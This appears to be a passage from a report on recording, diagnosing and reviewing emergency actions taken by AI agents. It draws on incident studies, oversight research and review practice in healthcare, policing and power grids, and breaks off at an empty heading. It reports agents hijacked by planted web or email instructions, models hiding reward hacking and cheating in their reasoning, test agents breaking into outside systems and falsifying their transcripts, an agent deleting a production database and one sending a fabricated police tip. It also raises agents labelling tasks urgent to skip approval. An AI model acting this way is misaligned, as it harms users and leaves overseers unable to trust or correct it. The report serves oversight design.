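*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information an investigator would need to test each one. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have built a weak filter, the user may have sent the agent to an unsafe page, and the model may have treated the page's text as a command. These can all be true at once, and each calls for a different remedy. To find out which are true, the investigator needs the filter's log, a copy of the page and the model's output.

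The table adapts their lists to emergency actions.

| What to record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as alerts, files and web pages | Whether the evidence justified the action |
| Instructions from the developer, the customer and the user | Whether the system stayed within them |
| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Which other copies may repeat a fault |
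| Tool calls, responses and error messages | What the system tried to do and whether it worked |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | What the system told people, and leads to possible causes |
| The time of each step | Whether there was time to ask somebody |
| Permissions, and who granted them | Whether somebody gave the system too much power |
| The affected systems before and after, and effects on people | What harm the action did and what staff can still undo |

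Ezell and colleagues cover nearly all of this, including the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. A review of an emergency action also has to cover people who appear in no tool's records. For example, if the software isolated the computer that prints medicine labels, someone has to ask the ward that got no labels how its patients were affected.

The record should treat the model and the software around it separately. An agent consists of a model and ordinary code that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. If that code cuts off the end of a long error message, a reviewer who finds the whole message in the server's log may blame the model for ignoring a warning it never received. After the Überlingen collision, German investigators recommended recording air traffic controllers' screens for much the same reason.

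### What is lost unless somebody saves it at once

An investigator can collect some of this evidence a week later. The customer's written policy will probably still be in the same folder, and the vendor can look up which version it had released. Other evidence can disappear sooner. A web page can change an hour after the agent reads it. A temporary permission expires, and the settings page then shows only current permissions. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may make a different decision if given the same alert again. To reproduce the original decision, an investigator needs the exact version, the settings and, where the software uses one, the seed that determined the random choices.

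Even a full log may not contain everything a reviewer needs. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent that logs screenshots of each page. The screenshots may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users also hold other relevant information, such as which accounts they had given the agent access to.

Developers also need to record what they changed between versions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI was unsure even with all its own documents, and an outside investigator without a list of the changes could hardly have begun to look for the cause.

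Companies delete logs to save storage and protect privacy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard initial period, extending that period if an investigation is needed, and keeping logs longer where agents handle money or can access people's accounts. An emergency action could trigger the extension automatically, because the organisation knows from the start that the action will need review.

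Storing logs for longer creates a privacy risk, since the log of a wrongful isolation may contain the affected employee's private files. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving the fuller record only to investigators who need it.

Without such a record, outsiders may know what happened but not why. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether the model had failed to distinguish the email's text from a user's request, or had identified the text as suspicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of emails might correct the first fault but would do little about the second.

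### Finding the evidence in a long record

A complete record can be too long for anyone to read carefully, so organisations will be tempted to have another AI model summarise it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with records of programming work. They took 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and cut each record off before the objection. A model then had to name the decision the user should check and cite the passages that showed it. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

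On average, three models cited at least one of the right passages in 66.7 per cent of the shortest third of the records, but in only 42.2 per cent of the longest third. An unaided summary is therefore most likely to point to the wrong evidence when the emergency was long, with many actions and alerts.

Sun and colleagues improved on this by sorting the record before the model read it. Their program groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, and gives every item a reference to its place in the original. On the longest records, this raised the average by about 11 percentage points, to 53 per cent. Across records of all lengths, the best of the eight models they tested scored 61 per cent, which means it cited none of the right passages in about four sessions out of ten.

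The references are useful even when the model is wrong, because a human reviewer can open the cited passage and see that it doesn't support the finding. Without a reference, the reviewer has to trust the summary or read everything. But a model can find the right passage and still misunderstand it. In some of the tests, models located the evidence better but described the decision worse.

In one of five trial cases, the method also exposed a misleading success message. An agent's checks of its connection to an outside service had passed, but the record contained only a stored reply that the program had reused, so nobody knew whether the connection worked. Similarly, a security log entry recording that a computer was successfully isolated may prove only that the software sent the command. A reviewer can find out whether the isolation worked by checking the computer's own records or the network's.

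### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not be the real reason for the action. Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable, because it then generates a new answer from whatever the question and the record contain.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that contained hints at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint was very probably the reason. The models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20 per cent of those cases. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarises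 the study, training that rewarded correct results made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in how they were scored also did not mention doing so in their reasoning.

In an emergency review, such an omission could hide a faulty detector. For example, an agent might isolate a computer only because of an odd file name but write that files were changing unusually fast. If the files were in fact changing that fast, a reviewer would have no reason to check the detector that flagged the name.

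The reasoning is still worth keeping. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models trained to reason give more faithful reasoning than other models, though it is far from perfect. It also describes a test of whether a model relies on its written reasoning, in which researchers insert an error into the text and let the model continue. If the error carries through to the answer, the model was relying on the text, and if the answer stays the same, it probably was not. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes another experiment, which found a closer link between reasoning and answer on problems that need more computation. An agent's notes from a long diagnosis of a server fault may therefore be better evidence than two sentences it wrote before a quick isolation, although neither study tested emergencies.

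An AI system's reasoning is stronger evidence when it admits misconduct than when it gives an innocent explanation. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests, which gave investigators something definite to look for in its actions. They also cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can teach a model to hide it. A developer that wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence should be careful about training the model to make that reasoning look better.

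Either way, the reviewer should compare what the agent wrote with what it did. In the odd file name example, an engineer could repeat the same signals with an ordinary name. If the agent no longer isolates the computer in most trials, the name mattered, whatever the agent wrote.

### Rerunning a case with one change

Researchers have extended this idea to whole sequences of actions. In a replay, they restore everything to its state just before one step, substitute a different action and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to measure how well AI models diagnose the failures of other AI agents.

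Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, adjusted stock and wrote to customers. The reviewing model read the complete record of a failed task, was told that it had failed, and chose one step and one replacement action. The program then rebuilt the shop's state up to that step, checking that every recorded response came out exactly as before, and ran the rest of the task five times. It did the same with the agent's original action, which gives the score:

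*repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action*

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted the tasks from randomly chosen steps and changed nothing, the agents completed them 27.7 per cent of the time. An engineer who applied a correction, reran the task once and saw it succeed could easily credit the correction for a success that was due to luck.

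In one case, the agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries and then sent an email that failed the final check. Nine of the 13 reviewing models proposed a different email. With seven of those emails, the agent completed the task in all five reruns, compared with one of five with the original, so each scored +80 points. Another model identified the compensation payment, one step earlier, as the error and changed the amount. The agent succeeded in three of five reruns without that change and in none with it. Both diagnoses might have looked reasonable in a written report.

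Grok 4.7 from xAI had the highest average repair, +51.3 points across 62 failed runs. After correction for the number of comparisons, the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. Individual diagnoses also varied by chance. When Canale and Soulis had one model review every case twice, it chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time. A second review by the same model can therefore show that a confident diagnosis is unstable.

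Four of the models also supervised the same runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The table gives the repair in percentage points.

| Model | Later diagnosis | Live intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
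| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was too large to attribute to chance. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and have the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. As a later reviewer, it more often placed its correction where the mistake occurred. It also had the information that the run had failed, which helps in finding a repair but can distort a judgement of blame. An organisation shouldn't assume that a model that explains accidents well will also prevent them.

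These results come from conditions very different from those of a human analyst reviewing a real emergency. The reviewers were models, the shop was simulated, and all the failures came from small models. Canale and Soulis list no institutional affiliation, and nobody else appears to have repeated their work yet.

A successful repair also doesn't identify the original cause. Suppose an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either having it read the policy or correcting the amount would repair the run, and either answer earns full credit in ReplayRCA. But a reviewer trying to prevent the next mistake needs to know that the agent skipped the policy, because otherwise the agent will handle other refunds without reading it.

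Replaying a real emergency is harder because nobody can restore the outside world to its earlier state. An engineer can feed the recorded signals to the same version of the security software and see whether it isolates the computer again, but can't rerun the attack to see what would have happened during a ten-minute wait for an analyst. EUROCONTROL could simulate an alternative course of events at Überlingen because the motion of two aircraft is fairly predictable, whereas an attacker may notice the delay and change plans. Engineers could still run a range of simulated attacks on a test network and count how many do serious harm in those ten minutes. This would at least replace a guess about *T* with an estimate whose assumptions others can check.

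### The Cruise crash

Good records also have to reach the people who review the action. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over was an automatic safety measure, meant to clear the traffic lane after certain collisions. Cruise later explained in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The recorded classification gave investigators a specific reason for the manoeuvre, and Cruise could then correct the software in the rest of its fleet.

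Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but didn't mention it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

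Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial written reports to the federal road safety regulator. In 2024, it agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

The officials could not assess the pull-over manoeuvre while they believed that the car had simply hit the woman and stopped. They depended on the company for the evidence and for a description of what to look for in it. Requiring the company to hand over the complete video would have helped. Requiring it to state every known injury and every movement of the car in writing would also have helped, because an official with dozens of reports to read may not watch a video to the end.

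### Access and delay

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much an outside reviewer depends on the developer. In both, agents under test got into computer systems without permission, so neither incident involved an emergency action.

The first incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine it on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them for the work. They concentrated on one week in July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

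OpenAI could remove any information that was not yet public, except the general terms of the arrangement. The researchers stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is informative because readers would have noticed if it had been missing or qualified. But readers can't judge from it whether OpenAI's remedies will work, which the researchers did not examine.

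Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The researchers also had to reconstruct the times of events and warn that these may be slightly off. An agent that takes emergency actions should therefore be unable to alter its own action record. A separate system should write the record, and reviewers should check it against logs from the computers that the agent acted on.

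METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could provide the basic facts sooner.

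The other incident concerned a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time, from documents that the government released:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff have recorded the incident | Up to 54 days |
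| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | About 36 hours |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. It found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so much of the delay may have come from the size of the search. An organisation can avoid such a search for emergency actions by having the system report each one as it happens. These reports would not reveal actions that the system fails to recognise as emergencies, or takes without authority.

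The time between finding the incident and reporting it is harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking was sensible, since a false warning would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August saying what it knew and what it was still checking. It then emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A minister admitted that the government could manage the mailbox better.

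Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The agency needed its own server logs to check OpenAI's account, and the email arrived 83 days after the agent got in. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would no longer have had the logs it needed for that check.

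## How is the emergency route kept from becoming the normal one?

An emergency route is quicker than the ordinary one, so it also attracts people who are just in a hurry. Usually the person who wants to act also declares the emergency, as when a nurse presses override at a drug cabinet or a detective writes "urgent" on a form. The prospect of a later review should discourage false declarations, but the review becomes less effective as false declarations become more common.

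Suppose one reviewer can examine 20 emergency actions a day. The reviewer keeps up if staff take 15 a day, but if they take 25, the backlog grows by five a day and after 30 days reaches 150 cases, or seven and a half days' work. Anyone who misuses the route at that point won't be questioned about it for over a week, and colleagues may notice that the misuse has had no consequences.

### Inflated urgency in British police work

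When British police want communications data such as call lists, they usually apply to IPCO. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the authority requesting the data sets the priority of its application. A Priority 2 application should get an answer within six working hours, while a Priority 4 application may wait until the end of the sixth working day.

IPCO reports that the share of applications marked Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 per cent. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, sometimes in breach of the official code of practice. The volume of Priority 2 applications also delayed routine ones, which would have given honest applicants a reason to mark theirs as urgent too. IPCO raised the issue with the authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the share fell.

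| Grade | Answer due | April 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 2 | Within six working hours | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| Priority 3 | By the end of the next working day | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Priority 4 | By the end of the sixth working day | 47.4% | 50.3% |

Priority 2 authorisations fell from about 6,300 a month to about 4,700, although the monthly total had risen. A drop of a quarter in seven months under pressure from IPCO suggests that real emergencies had not caused all of the earlier growth. The figures can't show whether the police also downgraded some applications that really were urgent.

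IPCO's staff still had to approve all these applications before anyone obtained the data. So the figures are good evidence that people overstate urgency when it gets them a faster answer, but little evidence of how well a later review would restrain them.

The most urgent applications (Priority 1) are closer to that case, because they bypassed the independent office that decided the others. In its report for 2018, IPCO said its inspectors examined a higher proportion of urgent cases and checked that the record made clear what was exceptional about each one. Concentrating inspections there makes sense, since nobody independent has seen those cases beforehand.

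### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but a doctor may suddenly have to treat another doctor's patient. Many record systems therefore let staff override the restriction, a practice called "breaking the glass". In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on these overrides. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions, and that the logs were too large to audit for misuse.

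*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites Norwegian figures on how often staff authorised their own access to records. About 45 per cent of users had done so, and about half of 100,000 records had been opened this way. The figures are second-hand and don't show how many of the accesses were improper. Most may have been for ordinary care that the access rules failed to foresee.

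Australia's national system, My Health Record, holds an online summary of each patient's health information, which the patient can lock with a code. Healthcare staff may override the code if someone faces a serious threat and the staff can't reasonably get the patient's consent, or if there is a serious threat to public health or safety.

ANAO, Australia's national audit office, found in 2019 that monthly use of the override had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The increase alone proves little, because the system was expanding at the time to cover nine in ten Australians. But only 8.2 per cent of the uses opened a record whose owner had restricted access. In the rest, staff had declared an emergency when there was no restriction to override. That looks more like confusion than snooping, and ANAO suggested more training.

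Every use led to a limited review, in which the agency that runs the system wrote to the healthcare organisation to ask about the circumstances. Some organisations never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, the agency had not referred any cases to the privacy regulator.

The regulator later ran its own survey, reported in OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), of 150 medical practices and 150 pharmacies. According to the system's log, all of them had used the override in 2022. Of the 222 that answered when asked how often they had used it, 145 said never and only 37 gave the right number. Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs. Eighty-nine had a policy on keeping records of emergency access, but almost half of those kept no such records.

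A manager who doesn't know that staff use the emergency route can't notice that they overuse it. The regulator could discover this only because the system logs every override automatically. An organisation that relies on staff, or on an AI agent, to report their own emergency actions has no such check.

### Finding the accesses worth questioning

If a log is too long to read, software can pick out the entries that need human review. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre imagine a patient who logs in to a hospital website and finds that many people she doesn't know have opened her record. Showing her which rule permitted this would explain little, because hospitals typically give access to far more people than need it. Making every doctor type a reason would take time on every access.

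Their software instead looks for a reason in data the hospital already has, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations could account for more than 94 per cent of accesses, which would still leave up to 6,000 unexplained in every 100,000. Some explained accesses may also be unjustified. If a nurse who treated a neighbour last week opens the record again out of curiosity, the software will count last week's treatment as the explanation.

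Hospitals already use filters of this general kind. At Johns Hopkins, whose record system holds almost six million records, a monitoring system alerts the privacy office when it detects a suspicious access, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018). *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that a monitoring system at another large hospital flagged 444 employees in seven months for opening, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. That is about two employees a day, few enough for someone to question each of them.

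The share of flagged accesses that are harmless depends on the filter. Yeng and colleagues tested several machine-learning methods on simulated logs. In one test, the most precise method was right about 65.5 per cent of the accesses it flagged, so about a third would have been false alarms. When the methods only had to tell malicious accesses from harmless ones, the best reached 99.8 per cent. Real staff behave less predictably than simulated ones, so a hospital should expect more false alarms than that.

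### Who declares the emergency when the actor is an AI?

Automatic containment software classifies an event as an emergency when its signals pass a threshold. The risk that people will exaggerate urgency to jump a queue doesn't apply here, but whoever sets the threshold in effect decides how often the software finds an emergency. For example, if an engineer lowers the memory alert for Microsoft's outage agent from 90 per cent to 70, the agent may act autonomously far more often, even though its permissions haven't changed.

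Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose software examines 10,000 events a day, of which ten are real attacks. It detects 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It then declares about 109 emergencies a day, nine of them real and about 100 false, so the emergency route becomes routine even though nobody has abused it.

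If a general AI agent can skip an approval by labelling its own task as urgent, training that rewards finished tasks could teach it to apply the label more freely. This is conjecture, but the outside researchers found agents at OpenAI that had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so an organisation shouldn't take an agent's word that there was no time to ask.

Others can also claim urgency to get an agent past a check. A fraudster posing as the finance director might tell a company's payment agent that a contract will collapse unless the money arrives by five. Or one agent might tell another that a manager has approved a deletion that can't wait. The second agent can't know whether the first has made a mistake, read planted instructions or invented the approval.

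Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as grounds for reporting a concern. If another agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. OpenAI's Model Spec by default gives no authority to text that a model finds in files, web pages or tool outputs, so a log line that reads "emergency, skip approval" would count only as information.

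People in real emergencies write urgent messages too, so an agent that distrusts such messages may fail to act when it should. The agent can often check a claim against something the sender doesn't control. If an email claims that a server is overheating, the agent can read the temperature sensor. When it can't verify a claim, it can limit itself to protective steps that staff can undo. It might hold a payment for two hours because of an unverified claim of fraud, but it shouldn't send one because of an unverified claim about a lost contract. The number of protective steps also needs a limit, since Enriquez's laboratory test showed that an attacker might cause an automatic defence to disable every account on a network.

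### Separating the request from the trigger

One safeguard is to prevent whoever wants to act from also being the one who declares the emergency. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a gatekeeper that carries out an AI agent's changes only if a valid certificate covers them, and refuses them if it can't check. Failures such as a network outage are handled through a separate emergency route. A human operator signs the request, and the gatekeeper verifies the signature and checks the change against an emergency policy. The override triggers an alert and is permanently recorded. The agent never holds the credentials for this route, so it can't use it, no matter how urgent it believes the situation is.

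Requiring the operator's signature first completely prevents agents from overusing the emergency route, but it also gives up the main advantage of an automated response. If ransomware starts at night while the operator is asleep, nobody is available to sign.

A second detector could provide a separate trigger without a human. In the example with 10,000 events, suppose the software may act only if two equally good detectors agree, and that their errors are independent. False alarms fall from about 100 a day to one, but the software responds to 8.1 of the ten attacks instead of nine. The change is worthwhile as long as a missed attack does less than about 110 times the harm of a false alarm. If a mistaken isolation takes an hour of one employee's time, a missed attack could easily do more than 110 times as much harm.

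It is also hard to make the two detectors independent. A new backup program that rewrites thousands of files may cause the same error in both, in which case the second adds little.

### Limits and expiry dates

An organisation can also limit how often the emergency route is available. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) includes controls such as resource quotas and pre-approved exceptions that expire after a set time and leave a record. If security software could isolate no more than ten computers an hour, a faulty update could not disconnect thousands overnight.

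But a limit slows the response to a large attack. If ransomware infects 200 machines and the AI can disconnect only ten an hour, 190 stay connected for at least the first hour. An attacker who knows the limit could also set off ten false alarms beforehand to use it up. The organisation can reduce both problems by alerting someone who can raise the limit when the AI reaches it, but it must then pay to keep someone on call.

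Expiry puts the burden on whoever wants the emergency measure to continue. This helps when people forget to end a measure, such as a temporary permission given to an agent during an outage. But protection can also lapse before anyone has reviewed the situation. If the software isolates an infected computer at 3:10 and the isolation expires after four hours, the computer reconnects at 7:10, fifty minutes before the analyst arrives. Expiry also doesn't prevent anyone from declaring a new emergency as soon as the old one ends, so a reviewer should look for repeated renewals.

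### Publishing the count

Counting emergency uses takes little effort if the system logs each one automatically, and the counts can reveal a trend that no single case would show. IPCO's monthly figures showed the growth of Priority 2, and anyone can use them to see whether that growth returns. A vendor could publish similar figures for automatic isolations, along with the number of computers protected, so that customers could tell whether isolations had become more frequent or the customer base had grown.

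A low count doesn't show that the uses were justified, however, as the Saudi hospital's poorly documented overrides illustrate. Managers who are judged by the count can also lower it by discouraging justified uses or recording them under another name. And a hospital with a busy emergency department will have more overrides than a quiet clinic, so ranking the two by count would penalize the hospital for having more emergency patients.

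### Making frequent exceptions ordinary

People sometimes overuse the emergency route because the ordinary one doesn't fit their work. Røstad's later thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that hospitals should fit access rules to how they actually care for patients. If a ward regularly receives patients from another, its doctors could get access to a patient's records when the transfer is booked, instead of having to break the glass each time.

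The Australian survey points to similar cases. Sixty-five respondents gave the patient's consent as a reason for using the emergency override, and the regulator warns staff not to use it when a patient has forgotten the access code. A quick way to reset the code would remove the temptation to use the override, whereas a warning leaves the pharmacist with no other way to open the record while the patient waits.

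An organisation can also remove a check that protects few people. In *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association advises hospitals to put a break-the-glass prompt on an employee's own patient record only if the employee asks for it. Staff who see fewer prompts may take the remaining ones more seriously, but an employee who doesn't know about the option loses some protection from curious colleagues.

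The larger drawback is that once a rule makes an action ordinary, the action is no longer reviewed, so nobody may notice if the rule is too broad. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules for an AI assistant blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. An organisation that turns a frequent exception into a rule should therefore keep checking a sample of the cases the rule covers.

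### Hesitation in a real emergency

Penalties deter misuse of the emergency route, but they can also deter people who ought to use it. OAIC's *My Health Record emergency access function* tells healthcare staff that they should rarely need the override and that unauthorised use may bring civil or criminal penalties. A doctor with an unconscious patient is clearly entitled to open the record, but a pharmacist who only suspects a dangerous drug interaction may be less sure, and may leave it closed to avoid risking a penalty. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure because the log has no entry when staff leave a record closed.

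The people who configure emergency software may become too cautious in the same way. An operator who has to explain false alarms but not missed attacks has a reason to raise the threshold until the software rarely acts. The number of emergency actions then falls, which may look like success. The operator can tell whether it is only by also looking at the attacks the software let through.

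## How should a review of emergency AI actions be designed?

Power companies review their automatic protection for missed emergencies as well as false alarms. When a short circuit occurs on a power line, a device called a protective relay detects it and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within a fraction of a second. No engineer could approve this in time, so the companies review it afterwards, under a standard that dates from 2005.

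### Checking relays on the power grid

The standard, PRC-004, comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. WECC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* gives the text of the standard's sixth version as it applies in British Columbia. A company whose breaker has opened has 120 days to determine whether its protection equipment misoperated. Equipment can misoperate by acting without need, acting too slowly or failing to act.

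A relay that fails to act leaves no action to review, so the standard also requires a review when staff intervened manually because the equipment failed. Backup equipment can also reveal a failure. If one company's breaker opens as a backup for trouble on another company's equipment, the first company must notify the second, which must then check its own relays.

Once a company has found a cause, it has 60 days to write a plan for correcting it and to assess whether its equipment elsewhere needs the same correction. Alternatively, it can explain why a correction is beyond its control or wouldn't make the grid more reliable. The standard sets no deadline for finding the cause, so a company that is still looking after a year doesn't yet need a plan.

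These reviews find many errors. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in that quarter in western North America, a rate of 4.3 per cent. This rate includes failures to act and slow responses, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's 99 per cent precision for Defender, which leaves out attacks the software never responded to. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports that misoperations in its region, farther east, had been more frequent year after year than the organization wanted.

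Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, reports that the misoperation rate in a third region, in the middle of the continent, was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, its lowest in six years, and credits continuing work on the problem. Reviews probably helped, but there is no similar region without reviews for comparison, and companies may also have replaced old equipment.

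Relays misoperate for reasons that are familiar from AI systems. NERC's president wrote in 2011 that somebody had usually chosen the wrong settings, coordinated two devices badly or neglected maintenance, and that an internal failure was rarely the cause.

US nuclear plants also review unplanned reactor shutdowns, normally before restarting. An idle reactor earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to finish the review quickly. A relay's owner has less reason to hurry, since the relay stays in service during the review.

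### Limits and triggers

Whoever sets the advance limits should write them down with their reasons, because a reviewer will later judge the action against them. The limits matter most for actions that a review could explain but not undo. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an AI agent at the software company PocketOS that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands.

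In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partners in five countries published guidance on AI agents. As quoted by TinyFish, it advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is sound advice for routine work, where caution only slows the agent down. In an emergency, a cautious limit may let ransomware spread, so whoever sets the limit should estimate both the harm the agent could do and the harm that restricting it could allow.

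The organisation then has to decide which actions start a review. Suppose an AI takes 300 emergency actions a month, six of them wrong, and a full review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 300 takes 100 hours. A random sample of 30 takes only ten hours but has a 53 per cent chance of containing none of the six. Even if the sample includes one, nobody reviews the other five, and the people they affected get no answer.

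The power industry chose to check every case. Texas RE, which oversees the grid in most of Texas, considered it essential to check that all protection operations were correct, because a single misoperation can spread into a widespread disturbance. The 1,223 operations in the west were also divided among many companies. A single hospital with 300 isolations a month might instead spend three minutes on each, only to check whether anything still needs to be undone, and fully review serious cases, complaints and a random sample. The short checks would take 15 hours and reviewing the sample another ten.

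None of this catches a failure to act. For that, the organisation needs review triggers outside the AI system, as the grid has. If staff disconnect an infected computer by hand, or a backup system stops an attack the main one missed, that should prompt a review of why the AI system didn't act. Such a review can still miss attacks that nobody discovers.

### Evidence, notice and interim restrictions

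The system should save the action record automatically as it acts, and store it where the agent can't alter it. How long to keep the record depends on how long people take to discover problems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Under PRC-004, companies keep their evidence for at least 12 months after completing each step, so it can't expire while a step is still open.

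People affected by an action need to hear about it sooner than the reviewer does, and they need less detail. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the system did to them, on what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. An identifying number for the action also helps, since a complaint that "the computer stopped working on Tuesday" is hard to match with a log.

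The organisation can send this notice at once or wait until it knows whether the action was right. An immediate notice will sometimes cause needless alarm, and it also warns the attacker if one controls the recipient's account. If the organisation waits, people go on relying on something that no longer works. It is usually better to send a short automatic message immediately, by a route that doesn't depend on the isolated machine. A fuller account can follow.

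The organisation must also decide what the system may do during the review. It can leave the system alone, require approval for the kind of action under review, confine the system to fewer machines or switch it off. How much protection people would lose should guide this choice, as it did for collision avoidance in aircraft. Restricting only the machines or actions in doubt loses the least protection, but it may be too narrow if nobody yet knows the cause.

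Restricting an AI agent can be harder than restricting ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services, and NIST's report identifies withdrawing credentials as an area that needs more work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also said an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond. The restriction may then have to be automatic, which would make it another emergency action that can be mistaken and needs review.

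### Who should review?

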